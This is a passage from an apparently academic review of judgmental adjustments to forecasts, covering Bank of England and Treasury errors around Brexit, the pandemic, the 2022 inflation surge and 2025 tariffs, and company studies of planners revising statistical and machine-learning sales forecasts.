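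Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, tested these kinds of judgement separately for British output growth and inflation. They changed the probabilities from statistical models just enough to match the professional forecasters' average, then did the same for the spread and for the skew (the imbalance between the two tails). Not all of the judgements helped, but those about the central figure tended to make the density forecasts more accurate at short horizons, where adjusted point forecasts have also done best. They define judgement as the whole difference between the forecasters' probabilities and the models', so here too it includes any recent information that the forecasters had and the models lacked.

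## Case histories: Brexit, the pandemic, the 2022 energy shock and the 2025 tariffs

Tracing a single event from the forecasters' assumptions to the outcome can sometimes show which assumption was wrong, which averages over many forecasts can't do. The four cases here are a skewed sample, because economists re-examine huge shocks and conspicuous failures but seldom a small tax change that forecasters got right. The cases also lack most of the records that a fair test needs. Brexit is the only one for which forecasters published a baseline that plainly left the event out. The cases can therefore show how errors arise, but not how often adjusting for an event improves a forecast.

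### Brexit and the recession that did not come

In May 2016, a month before the referendum on European Union membership, HM Treasury (2016) estimated how a vote to leave would affect the British economy over the following two years. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* (2017) notes that any estimate was highly uncertain because no country had left the EU before.

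The Treasury got round the problem by treating the vote as a large rise in uncertainty, which had happened before. It combined six measures of uncertainty, including surveys and the expected volatility of share prices, into one index going back to 1989. It then used a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations in which each variable depends on the past values of all the variables, to estimate how spending had responded when the index rose. The main scenario assumed a rise of one standard deviation, and a "severe" scenario assumed 1.5.

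The Treasury entered the results in the National Institute's global model, scaling them so that consumption and business investment fell by as much as their largest falls in the VAR. It also raised borrowing costs by 1.3 percentage points for companies and 0.7 for households, lowered sterling by 12 per cent, and included the early effects of a long-run loss of trade. It held the Bank of England's interest rate fixed.

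The Treasury held uncertainty at its new level for all eight quarters, although it expected the actual level to fluctuate. The VAR showed how the effects of a typical shock develop over time, but the Treasury matched only the peak effects and took the timing from the larger model.

The next table compares both scenarios with the first official estimates of growth and with the baseline, an Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that assumed the country would stay in the EU. Growth is in per cent per quarter.

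| Quarter | OBR baseline | Main scenario | Severe scenario | First official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Q3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2016 Q4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2017 Q1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2017 Q2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2017 Q3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2017 Q4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2018 Q1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2018 Q2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
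| Two years together | 4.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 3.1 |

The economy grew in every quarter. After two years GDP was about 1.2 per cent below the baseline, a third of the 3.6 per cent the Treasury had predicted. The Treasury had also expected about 520,000 more people to be unemployed, but the unemployment rate fell from 4.9 to about 4 per cent.

The baseline could have been wrong for reasons other than Brexit, so the 1.2 per cent does not measure Brexit's effect. But the worst error was clearly in the first two quarters, when growth matched or beat the baseline. The Treasury was right about the direction of sterling's move and roughly right about its size, but wrong about how quickly households and firms would cut their spending.

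Part of the gap came from policy. In August 2016 the Bank of England cut its interest rate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, bought more bonds and offered banks cheap funding, so borrowing costs fell, whereas the Treasury had assumed they would rise. But a quarter-point cut seems too small to explain most of a gap of more than two percentage points. The Treasury also published only a main scenario, which it described as cautious, and a worse one, so its range included nothing as mild as the outcome.

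The Bank made a similar mistake after the vote, when the result was known. In its *Inflation Report* of August 2016, it cut its forecast for 2017 growth from 2.3 per cent to 0.8, even after allowing for the new stimulus. It raised the figure to 1.4 per cent in November and 2.0 in February, and the first official estimate was 1.8. The May forecast, which assumed a vote to remain, was 0.5 points too high, and the August one was 1.0 point too low. Measured against that first estimate, the adjustment doubled the error, although a cut half as large would have reduced it.

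### The pandemic and the furlough scheme

The pandemic, by contrast, was a shock so large that any model without an adjustment was useless for a while. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those of three models run without the staff's judgement. For GDP growth in the quarter of publication, the models' RMSEs were 2.8 to 3.3 times the Bank's. The report attributes much of this gap to the staff's judgement during the pandemic, but the staff also had more recent data than the models.

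The result is reversed for unemployment in the same quarter, where a simple equation using only past unemployment had an RMSE about a third of the Bank's. The evaluation attributes part of this to the furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of staff whose employers had no work for them. The Bank assumes in its forecasts that the government will follow its announced policies, so each forecast included a jump in unemployment when the scheme was due to end. The government then extended the scheme several times.

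Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's methods after its large inflation errors. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), points out that people widely expected another extension in February 2021. The convention excluded it from the forecast anyway. The government announced the extension shortly afterwards, and unemployment came in lower than forecast. The error was about how long a policy would last, and the forecasters had the information to avoid it.

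In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry describe their unemployment equation, which predicted a large jump in 2020 because falls in output had led to job losses in the past. Adding a term for the furlough scheme brought the forecasts close to the outcomes, perhaps a little below them. But they could add the term only once they had data to estimate the scheme's effect.

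In *Forecasting the Covid-19 recession and recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2022) adjusted their 2020 forecasts of quarterly US growth by amounts similar to the errors the same models had made during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the recovery after it. The models predict growth from monthly indicators. If a model had been 1.5 points too optimistic at the matching stage of the earlier crisis, for example, a new forecast of −1.0 would become −2.5. This is an intercept correction that uses residuals from a past event instead of the latest quarter.

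The adjustment brought the estimates for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the outcome, and did better than the other remedies tested, such as averaging models. But it wrongly predicted a much slower recovery than the unadjusted models did, with lasting damage to growth. It used the financial crisis as a guide, but US output fell by about 9 per cent in the first half of 2020, more than twice the fall of 2008–09. Output then regained its earlier peak in about a year, whereas it had taken about three years to regain its 2007 peak. After 2008, banks and households spent years repairing their finances, while much of the activity lost in 2020 could resume when businesses reopened.

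Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, dealt with a different difficulty. A few months of extreme data can distort every coefficient in a model that is otherwise sound. They multiply the usual size of the model's residuals by a factor s, which is 1 before March 2020 and takes separately estimated values in March, April and May. After that it fades towards 1:

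s, j months after May = 1 + (s in May − 1) × ρʲ

If the factor s is 9 in May and ρ is 0.5, s falls to 5 in June, 3 in July and 2 in August. An observation's weight in the estimation is proportional to 1/s², so May counts for 1/81 of an ordinary month and August for 1/4. The data determine how much volatility rises and how fast it fades.

Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping the extreme months could be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but was a bad way to produce forecasts, because the model then greatly understated uncertainty about the future. Their ρ is a decay rate for volatility, not for the event effect, so a forecaster using the method still has to decide separately whether the pandemic will change the path of output in a way the model's ordinary lags don't capture.

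### Britain's inflation error of 2022

In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 3.4 per cent at the end of 2022. Castle and Hendry compare this with an outcome of 9.2 per cent. That figure matches the official index that includes homeowners' housing costs, but the Bank forecasts the consumer prices index (CPI), which excludes them. CPI inflation averaged 10.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2022, so the forecast was 7.4 percentage points too low.

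The Bank had already raised its forecasts sharply before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, although the war is the usual explanation. The table gives the peak the Bank expected at each stage. The figures come from the 2026 evaluation, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report November 2021* (2021), a letter to the chancellor from the Bank of England (2021) and the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2022* (2022).

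| Forecast made | Expected peak in CPI inflation, per cent | Expected date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 4.0 | Fourth quarter of 2021 |
| November 2021 | About 5 | April 2022 |
| December 2021 | About 6 | April 2022 |
| February 2022 | About 7¼ | April 2022 |
| Outcome | 11.1 | October 2022 |

Inflation in April 2022 was 9.0 per cent, about 4 points above the November forecast. More than half of that miss had appeared by early February, as energy futures rose and shortages pushed up the prices of traded goods. The Bank already knew about these shocks in November, but they then grew. The rest of the miss arose after the February forecast, and the war can explain only part of it.

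In November 2021 the Bank of England (2021) applied a fixed rule to energy prices, assuming that wholesale prices would follow the futures market for six months and then stay flat. It also ran an alternative in which they followed the futures market throughout. The Bank of England's *Opening remarks November 2021* (2021) report that inflation then returned to target three quarters sooner. Futures prices implied that energy would get cheaper, so the alternative would have made the Bank's error for late 2022 even larger.

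The same rule failed in the other direction in August 2022. Gas prices were near their peak, and under the rule the Bank assumed they would stay there for the rest of the forecast period. From November 2022 the Bank followed the futures market for the whole forecast period, partly because the government had begun to cap household energy bills on that basis. Prices then fell faster than the futures implied. The August and November forecasts both predicted a long decline in GDP that did not happen. The evaluation attributes this error partly to the energy assumption and partly to an overestimate of how much expensive energy reduces activity.

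The evaluation breaks down the error in the August 2021 forecast, which was 8.2 points too low for the fourth quarter of 2022:

| Source of the error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices higher than assumed | About 4 |
| Global export prices higher than forecast, with their usual effect on British prices | Nearly 1 |
| A larger and faster effect of those export prices than usual | About 2 |
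| Remainder, by subtraction | About 1 |

The first two rows are mainly errors in the inputs, which a better understanding of the British economy would not have prevented. The third comes from misjudging the effect of a given rise in import prices. The split is approximate, because the Bank's staff estimated the energy effect with a model they had since improved and the third row from a separate analysis of goods prices. The energy row is not solely the effect of the war, since gas prices had already risen by more than 600 per cent in the year to January 2022.

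Higher interest rates also made the forecast error look smaller. The August 2021 forecast assumed that the Bank's rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but it rose by 5.15. If the rate had followed the assumed path, inflation would probably have been even higher.

#### How long the inflation lasted

The November forecast put inflation about 3 points above the 2 per cent target in April 2022 and 1.4 points above it at the end of the year, which implied that the excess would halve about every seven months. Once inflation had peaked, the excess fell about as fast, from 9.1 points in October 2022 to 2.6 a year later. The forecast got the speed of the decline about right mostly by luck, because energy prices fell faster than anyone had assumed. Wages and domestic prices kept rising much faster than the Bank had expected.

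The two-year-ahead forecasts show this more clearly. For those made since August 2021, inflation was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Errors in the inputs, including energy prices, explain little of the inflation miss. The evaluation attributes the miss mainly to "second-round effects", in which workers seek higher pay because prices have risen, and firms raise prices again to cover the cost. In one model, these effects added nearly 1 point to inflation in late 2023. The evaluation does not rule out a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages.

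Bernanke found a likely source of the error in the Bank's main model, COMPASS, which assumed that people always expect inflation to return to 2 per cent in the long run. The model's forecasts tended to show the economy returning to normal too quickly. Another Economics Observatory article also blames too much faith in such "anchored" expectations for the Bank's early view that the rise would be temporary.

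The Monetary Policy Committee corrected for this by hand, adding an allowance for second-round effects to its inflation and wage forecasts. From August 2023 it assumed that these effects would take longer to fade than they had taken to build up. In the November 2025 forecast, the allowance peaks in 2024 and disappears by the end of 2027. The Bank of England reports that these adjustments reduced its errors on average, but does not say by how much. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to providing a record of an adjustment for persistence.

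Forecasters could also assume too much persistence. In August 2022, Castle and Hendry used their own model to predict inflation of 12.5 per cent, because they assumed that wages would rise as much as prices. In fact, about 80 per cent of the price increase passed into wages, and they report that inflation was 10 per cent.

Bernanke was more worried about how such adjustments accumulate. The staff began each forecast from the previous one, and the committee usually added new judgements to the old ones. An adjustment kept round after round can hide a fault in the model, or a change in the economy that calls for a different model. Bernanke recommended that staff regularly review any variable whose forecast depends mostly on judgement. He also wanted the Bank to work out how much of each past error came from its models, judgements and assumed inputs.

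The evaluation also compares the Bank's forecasts with those from COMPASS run without judgement. From 2015 to 2025, the unadjusted model was about as accurate as the Bank at forecasting inflation one year ahead, and its RMSE was about 10 per cent lower at two and three years. The evaluation treats these longer-range results as broadly similar. The comparison favours the model because it uses the version adopted in 2025, after the Bank had improved its treatment of energy in response to this episode. It therefore doesn't show what the committee would have published in 2021 if it had not adjusted the older model's forecasts.

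Private forecasters of British inflation did no better. From the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, the RMSE of one-year-ahead inflation forecasts was 4.60 points for the Bank and 4.67 for the average of private forecasters, and over the longer period from 2015 their errors had a correlation of 0.97. Among other central banks, each forecasting inflation in its own economy, the RMSE was about 5 points for the European Central Bank and Sweden's central bank, but 4.22 for New Zealand's, 3.63 for Norway's and 3.07 for Canada's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. So the Bank's particular judgements were probably not the main cause of its error. But forecasters who shared assumptions about energy and expectations would have made the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show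 that it was unavoidable.

### The 2025 tariffs

When the United States raised tariffs steeply in the spring of 2025, forecasters again had to decide how long the effect on inflation would last. A tariff that raises consumer prices by 1 per cent over a year takes annual inflation from 2 to 3 per cent. If nothing else changes, inflation returns to 2 per cent the year after, but prices stay 1 per cent higher than they would have been (a level shift). The rise in inflation lasts longer if firms pass the cost on slowly, or if workers win higher pay to make up for higher prices.

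Federal Reserve policymakers mostly assumed the temporary version. At the Jackson Hole conference in August 2025 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, called a one-time shift in the price level a reasonable base case, while warning that it would take time to work through. The policymakers' median projections had the same shape. The figures are for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, over the four quarters of each year:

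| Projection made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| March 2025 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| June 2025 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| September 2025 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| December 2025 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Between December 2024 and June 2025 the median rose by 0.6 points for 2025, 0.2 for 2026 and 0.1 for 2027. If tariffs caused the whole revision, the policymakers expected them to raise prices by about 0.9 per cent, with two thirds of the rise in the first year. By September the total had grown to 1.1 per cent. All of the increase since June was for 2026, which suggests that they now expected firms to pass on the cost more slowly. However, the policymakers did not publish a separate estimate of the effect of tariffs, and some had probably already allowed for them in December 2024.

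By December 2025, with most of the year's data available, the median for 2025 was within 0.1 points of June's. The first-year figure had proved accurate, although the government had repeatedly announced, suspended and renegotiated tariffs. But this accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the inflation would last, because a one-time rise in prices and the start of lasting inflation both raise the first year's figure. Their effects on the annual rate differ only after the initial price increases have dropped out of it.

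The tariffs did not stay in place long enough for a clean test of whether their effect on inflation was temporary. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of them did not authorise tariffs, and the government turned to other laws to replace them. Slower goods inflation after the ruling could mean that the effect was temporary or that some of the tariffs had gone. A better test would compare the prices of heavily taxed imports with service prices and wages, which should keep rising unusually fast only if the tariffs had set off lasting inflation.

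## Company records of manual changes to sales forecasts

McNees had 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, covering only about a dozen quarters. A company with a few hundred products makes that many forecasts in a few months, and its software often stores the baseline, the planner's figure and the actual sales together. But until the 2000s, researchers had seen few of these records. Mathews and Diamantopoulos had published four studies of a single company, in which managers' revisions improved accuracy, sometimes only slightly, but introduced some bias.

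### Four companies and 12,000 adjustments

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Three made pharmaceuticals, food and household products respectively, and the fourth was a national retailer. The working paper *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives the results in more detail. The manufacturers forecast one month ahead and the retailer one week ahead. As at the manufacturer in Trapero and colleagues' promotion study, software produced each baseline, mostly by exponential smoothing, and staff from several departments agreed on the final figure. The researchers watched this process and interviewed the forecasters. They excluded products that sold fewer than 10 units in the period.

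The table shows how often each company adjusted its forecasts. The last two columns come from a regression that tested whether higher adjusted forecasts were matched by equally higher sales. The ideal figure is 1. A figure of 0.75 means that, for products with equally variable sales, a forecast 100 units higher than another went with actual sales only 75 units higher on average.

| Company | Forecasts | SKUs | Adjusted, per cent | Raised forecasts: sales per extra unit forecast | Lowered forecasts: sales per extra unit forecast |
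|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 213 | 63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Food | 2,360 | 296 | 92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Household products | 2,803 | 244 | 61 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 191 | 14 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 592 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Raised forecasts did worse than lowered ones at every company. The retailer adjusted the smallest share of its forecasts, probably because its four forecasters had more than 26,000 to handle each week.

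On average, adjustment improved accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' gain at 3.6 points of mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). This measure expresses each error as a percentage of actual sales and then averages the percentages. The gain is small because it combines a large improvement from lowering forecasts with a large loss from raising them:

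| Result | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adjustments | 4,013 | 3,392 | 3,049 | 2,409 |
| MAPE, baseline | 29.1 | 46.9 | 32.1 | 40.9 |
| MAPE, adjusted | 39.6 | 26.6 | 64.9 | 28.5 |
| Median percentage error, baseline | 20.2 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 25.0 |
| Median percentage error, adjusted | 17.6 | 15.7 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
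| Wrong direction, per cent of adjustments | 34 | 28 | 51 | 21 |
| Right direction but too large, per cent | 32 | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Right direction but too small, per cent | 34 | 47 | 17 | 46 |

Most of the loss of accuracy came from adjustments in the wrong direction. When a manufacturer raised a forecast that it should have lowered, the percentage error grew by an average of 44 points. These cases made up about a third of the upward adjustments, so they added about 15 points to the average error. Upward adjustments in the right direction reduced it by only about 3 points in total, because those that went too far offset some of the gains from the cautious ones.

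Fildes and Goodwin calculate that adjustments would have improved the manufacturers' MAPE by more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes. That figure seems to be the average gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points, still much better than 3.6.

### Large and small adjustments

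Fildes and colleagues also split the adjustments at the median size for each direction and organisation. The figures are the percentages that went in the right direction:

| Adjustment | Manufacturers, smaller half | Manufacturers, larger half | Retailer, smaller half | Retailer, larger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 55 | 74 | 36 | 61 |
| Lowered | 63 | 79 | 77 | 82 |

The researchers interpret the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was. A planner who knows that a big customer has cancelled an order will make a large change, while one who has heard a rumour will make a smaller one. This is plausible, but the researchers had no separate measure of reliability. Some small adjustments may not have been based on any information. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters sometimes changed a figure slightly to show that they were doing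 their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts for products discussed early, before they get tired.

Larger adjustments produced larger average gains in accuracy in the four-company data, but the very largest upward ones caused much of the loss of accuracy in the promotion weeks that Trapero and colleagues studied. These results are compatible because a large adjustment is more likely to go in the right direction, but it adds more error when it goes in the wrong one and has more room to overshoot. In the regression, the bias in the final forecasts also grew with the size of the adjustment.

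Adjustments also helped more when a product's sales were less variable. Sometimes the manufacturers left a forecast alone when they should have adjusted it. Their unadjusted forecasts had a MAPE of 60.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for repeating the previous month's sales. The median errors were 13.6 and 22.2 per cent respectively, so the unadjusted forecasts were usually more accurate, and a minority of very bad ones account for their high average error.

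### How the error measure can reverse the verdict

In the manufacturers' data, upward adjustments raised the mean percentage error but lowered the median. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, explain how percentage errors produce such contradictions. Each error is divided by actual sales, so the same miss in units gives a much larger percentage error when sales turn out low. Sales have usually turned out low when a forecast was wrongly raised, so these mistakes tend to give large percentage errors.

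Suppose a planner raises a baseline of 100 units to 150 in each of three months:

| Actual sales | Baseline error, units | Adjusted error, units | Baseline error, per cent | Adjusted error, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 160 | 60 | 10 | 37.5 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Average | 70 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 77.1 |

The planner was right twice and wrong once, and reduced the average error in units by 24 per cent. The median percentage error fell from 50 to 25. But the MAPE rose, because the 50 units added to the error in the bad month count as 100 percentage points, while the 50 units removed in the best month count as 25.

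By contrast, MAPE favours downward adjustments. If a planner lowers a forecast from 100 to 50 and sales are 40 in one month and 120 in another, the average error is 40 units both before and after the change, but the MAPE falls from 83 to 42 per cent. A company that scores its planners by MAPE therefore rewards low forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes cite an example in which sales are equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 units. A forecast of 30 has the smallest expected error in units, but a forecast of about 22, the square root of 10 × 50, has the smallest expected percentage error. A planner who lowered every forecast from 30 to 22 would appear to add value when scored by MAPE.

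Their alternative is to compare the two forecasts separately for each product. Let rᵢ be the MAE of the adjusted forecasts for product i divided by the MAE of its baseline forecasts, and nᵢ the number of forecasts for that product. For m products, the average relative MAE is

(r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1/(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

This measure is a geometric mean, so if adjustment halves the error for one product and doubles it for another with the same number of forecasts, the result is 1, meaning no overall change. An ordinary average of ½ and 2 is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest that adjustment made the forecasts worse. The measure assumes that a miss of 20 units is twice as bad as a miss of 10, and that too much stock is as bad as too little. It also gives a slow seller as much weight as a bestseller with the same number of forecasts.

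Davydenko and Fildes applied both kinds of measure to a longer series of records from the household products company. The data covered 412 SKUs from March 2004 to July 2007 and included 4,779 adjustments, 71 per cent of them upward.

| Measure | Raised, baseline | Raised, adjusted | Lowered, baseline | Lowered, adjusted | All, baseline | All, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, most extreme values removed | 31.0 | 40.6 | 48.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
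| Median percentage error | 25.5 | 20.7 | 23.9 | 17.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The company's planners made its forecasts worse as measured by MAPE, but reduced the error by 10 per cent as measured by average relative MAE. On the second measure, even their upward adjustments helped slightly. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, had found a similar conflict between measures at a consumer goods company. Upward adjustments there left the MAPE unchanged at 26 per cent but cut the relative MAE by about 12 per cent, while downward adjustments cut it by about 20 per cent. Both sets of records begin in March 2004 and may overlap, so the two findings may not be independent.

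Lowering forecasts improved accuracy more than raising them did, although the percentage measure exaggerates the difference. The relative measure shows a gain of 29 per cent from lowering and only 4 per cent from raising. Davydenko and Fildes also found that 66 per cent of downward adjustments and 53 per cent of upward ones brought the forecast closer to the outcome, a count that doesn't depend on what the error is divided by.

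The choice of measure also casts doubt on a well-known negative result from the pharmaceutical industry. In 2009 Franses and Legerstee reported that experts at one drug company adjusted around 90 per cent of the model's forecasts, and a year later they concluded that the adjusted forecasts were no better than the model's. Davydenko and Fildes point out that Franses and Legerstee compared root mean squared percentage errors, which have MAPE's fault in a stronger form because squaring gives even more weight to months with very low sales. In the three-month example above, this measure rises from 68 to 116 per cent although the average miss in units falls. The percentage errors therefore don't establish that the experts added nothing, though that may still be true.

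### The pooled records of 2025

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is the largest comparison across companies. It analyzes about 147,000 forecasts from six studies with the same method, which removes one source of disagreement between earlier results. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of SKUs. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically improved them.

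Results vary widely between datasets, so a company can't assume that the overall average applies to its own planners. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) quotes figures from a 2023 version of the analysis, in which improvements ranged across datasets from 16.5 to 84.4 per cent for accuracy and from 37.5 to 77.5 per cent for bias. These are probably the shares of SKUs that improved. If so, adjustment was harmful for most products in at least one dataset and helpful for the great majority in another.

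Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, found that about half of the adjusted forecasts in the six datasets were more accurate. That is somewhat better than random adjustments would achieve. If a baseline is equally likely to be too high or too low, a random adjustment will go the wrong way half the time, and some of the rest will overshoot so far that they also add to the error. The planners therefore probably had some useful information, but adjustments made for poor reasons offset much of its value.

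The 2025 analysis is harsher, finding only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or carried little information. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast as one such cue. Correcting for a past error can make the next forecast worse if the cause of the error has already ended, as in the payroll example from the General Motors strikes.

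This evidence is about adjustments in general, and most of the cues in it are patterns in the sales and forecast history. If a planner correctly allowed for a competitor's factory fire, the only sign of that knowledge in the data would be an unusually good forecast. The pooled results therefore show that planners often adjusted without good information, but not how well the same planners did when they knew of a particular event.

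### Planners who override machine learning

The software in the four-company study was fairly crude, and planners could often improve its forecasts just by noticing when they had gone wrong. Newer systems leave planners less to correct. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European grocery retailer in 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day.

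*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, KLU, reports that planners changed about 5 per cent of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and that half of the changes helped. On average, the planners did not improve accuracy. They were more likely to change forecasts for expensive products, and freshness and discounts also influenced their decisions to intervene. Large increases, such as doubling the system's figure, were often inaccurate and were more common than large cuts, which were generally more accurate.

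One cause of error was double counting. The system already allowed for weather and discounts, and planners tended to allow for them again. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 130 ice creams for a hot Saturday, including 30 extra because of the heat. A planner who also estimates that the heat will add 30 sales may raise the forecast to 160. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the change can make the forecast worse, because nobody can tell from the figure of 130 what it already includes.

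KLU also reports that planners could raise the chance of a better forecast to more than 70 per cent in certain cases where they had information that the system lacked, such as local events or competitors' actions. This is the most encouraging figure in the company records for adjusting forecasts for one-off events. But the researchers had data on products, weather and holidays, not the planners' reasons, so the figure does not directly measure how often adjustments for local events succeeded.

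More recent records show that the size of an adjustment depends partly on what planners think of the software. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners lowered forecasts from systems that had been running too high and raised them when systems had been running too low. They reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, and made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. These findings don't show whether the adjustments helped, but they do mean that a large adjustment shortly after a company installs new software may reflect disappointment with the software rather than an event.

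### Why raising a forecast goes wrong more often

Fildes and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to optimism. Someone who has planned a sales promotion, or just heard about it from an enthusiastic colleague in marketing, tends to expect too much of it. If planners were optimistic about everything, they would also lower forecasts by too little, leaving them too high. At the manufacturers, 66 per cent of raised forecasts were too high, but only 46 per cent of lowered ones were, and the median lowered forecast was about 2 per cent below actual sales. The working paper's regression finds some upward bias in lowered forecasts, but much less than in raised ones. Optimism confined to good news therefore fits the data much better than general optimism does.

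Sales targets and office politics could have the same effect. A manager who wants a bigger budget for a product has a reason to push its forecast up, but a salesperson whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a reason to keep it down. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1994 survey of American companies in which 70 per cent of respondents preferred to forecast too low. In another study, 92 per cent of a multinational's forecasters thought that politics influenced their forecasts, but nobody recorded in which direction. The evidence from the four companies is also inconclusive, because the pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast too high, yet its adjusted forecasts were the least biased.

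At the retailer, the main cause was probably a wish to avoid running out of stock. Fildes and Goodwin learned that its forecasters often entered the amount to hold in stock as the forecast. If the system predicted sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that only unusually high demand would empty the shelves. If demand were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, a stock of 550 would be enough 84 per cent of the time, and a target of 98.5 per cent would require about 610. Such a figure may be a sensible stock level, but it will usually be too high as a forecast.

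The retailer's numbers support this account. When planners raised a forecast, the baseline had a median error of zero, so there was typically nothing to correct. The errors also persisted. In a regression that allowed for recent sales and the baseline, 57 per cent of one week's error carried over into the next, compared with less than 20 per cent at the manufacturers. Deliberate padding would produce this persistence, whereas misjudged promotions should produce errors that come and go. Fahimnia and colleagues report experimental evidence that a high target for product availability pushes people's forecasts up even when they are told to predict the most likely demand. But padding every forecast, like general optimism, should also leave the lowered ones too high, so it can't easily explain the manufacturers' results.

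Planners may also have better information about bad news. They may know that a promotion has ended, that a customer has cancelled an order or that the factory can't supply a product. Sales also cannot fall below zero, while the gain from a new promotion has no such limit and depends on how shoppers respond. This would explain why downward adjustments went in the right direction more often. It also fits the weights that Fildes and colleagues estimated for the manufacturers' adjustments, which work like the best weights that McNees calculated for economic forecasts. The best weight on a downward adjustment was 0.99, so the size of planners' downward adjustments was almost exactly right on average. The best weight on an upward adjustment was 0.45, so planners should have made less than half the change.

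Some of this apparent knowledge may have required no inside information. When the retailer's planners lowered forecasts, the MAPE was 28.5 per cent, compared with 40.9 for the baseline, but repeating last week's sales would have given 24.5. Those planners may only have noticed that the software was slow to follow a fall in sales. The manufacturers' lowered forecasts were more accurate than repeating last month's sales, with a MAPE of 26.6 per cent against 41.4, which is better evidence that their planners knew something about the month ahead.

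Poor timing does not explain why upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. If planners had expected a real effect too early, for example because a promotion took a few weeks to have an impact, their next adjustment for the same product should usually have been right. At the manufacturers, 33 per cent of the adjustments that followed one in the wrong direction also went in the wrong direction, about the same as the overall rate of 32 per cent. For upward adjustments, the figure was 43 per cent, compared with the usual 34 per cent.

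Optimism about good news, pressure from colleagues and better information about bad news would each make raised forecasts do worse than lowered ones. A researcher who has only the baseline, the adjusted forecast and the sales figure therefore can't tell these explanations apart. The researcher would also need to know who asked for each change and what they knew at the time. It would point to optimism if planners overestimated promotions even when they had full details and nothing to gain, and to pressure if the bias appeared only in products whose managers were competing for a budget.

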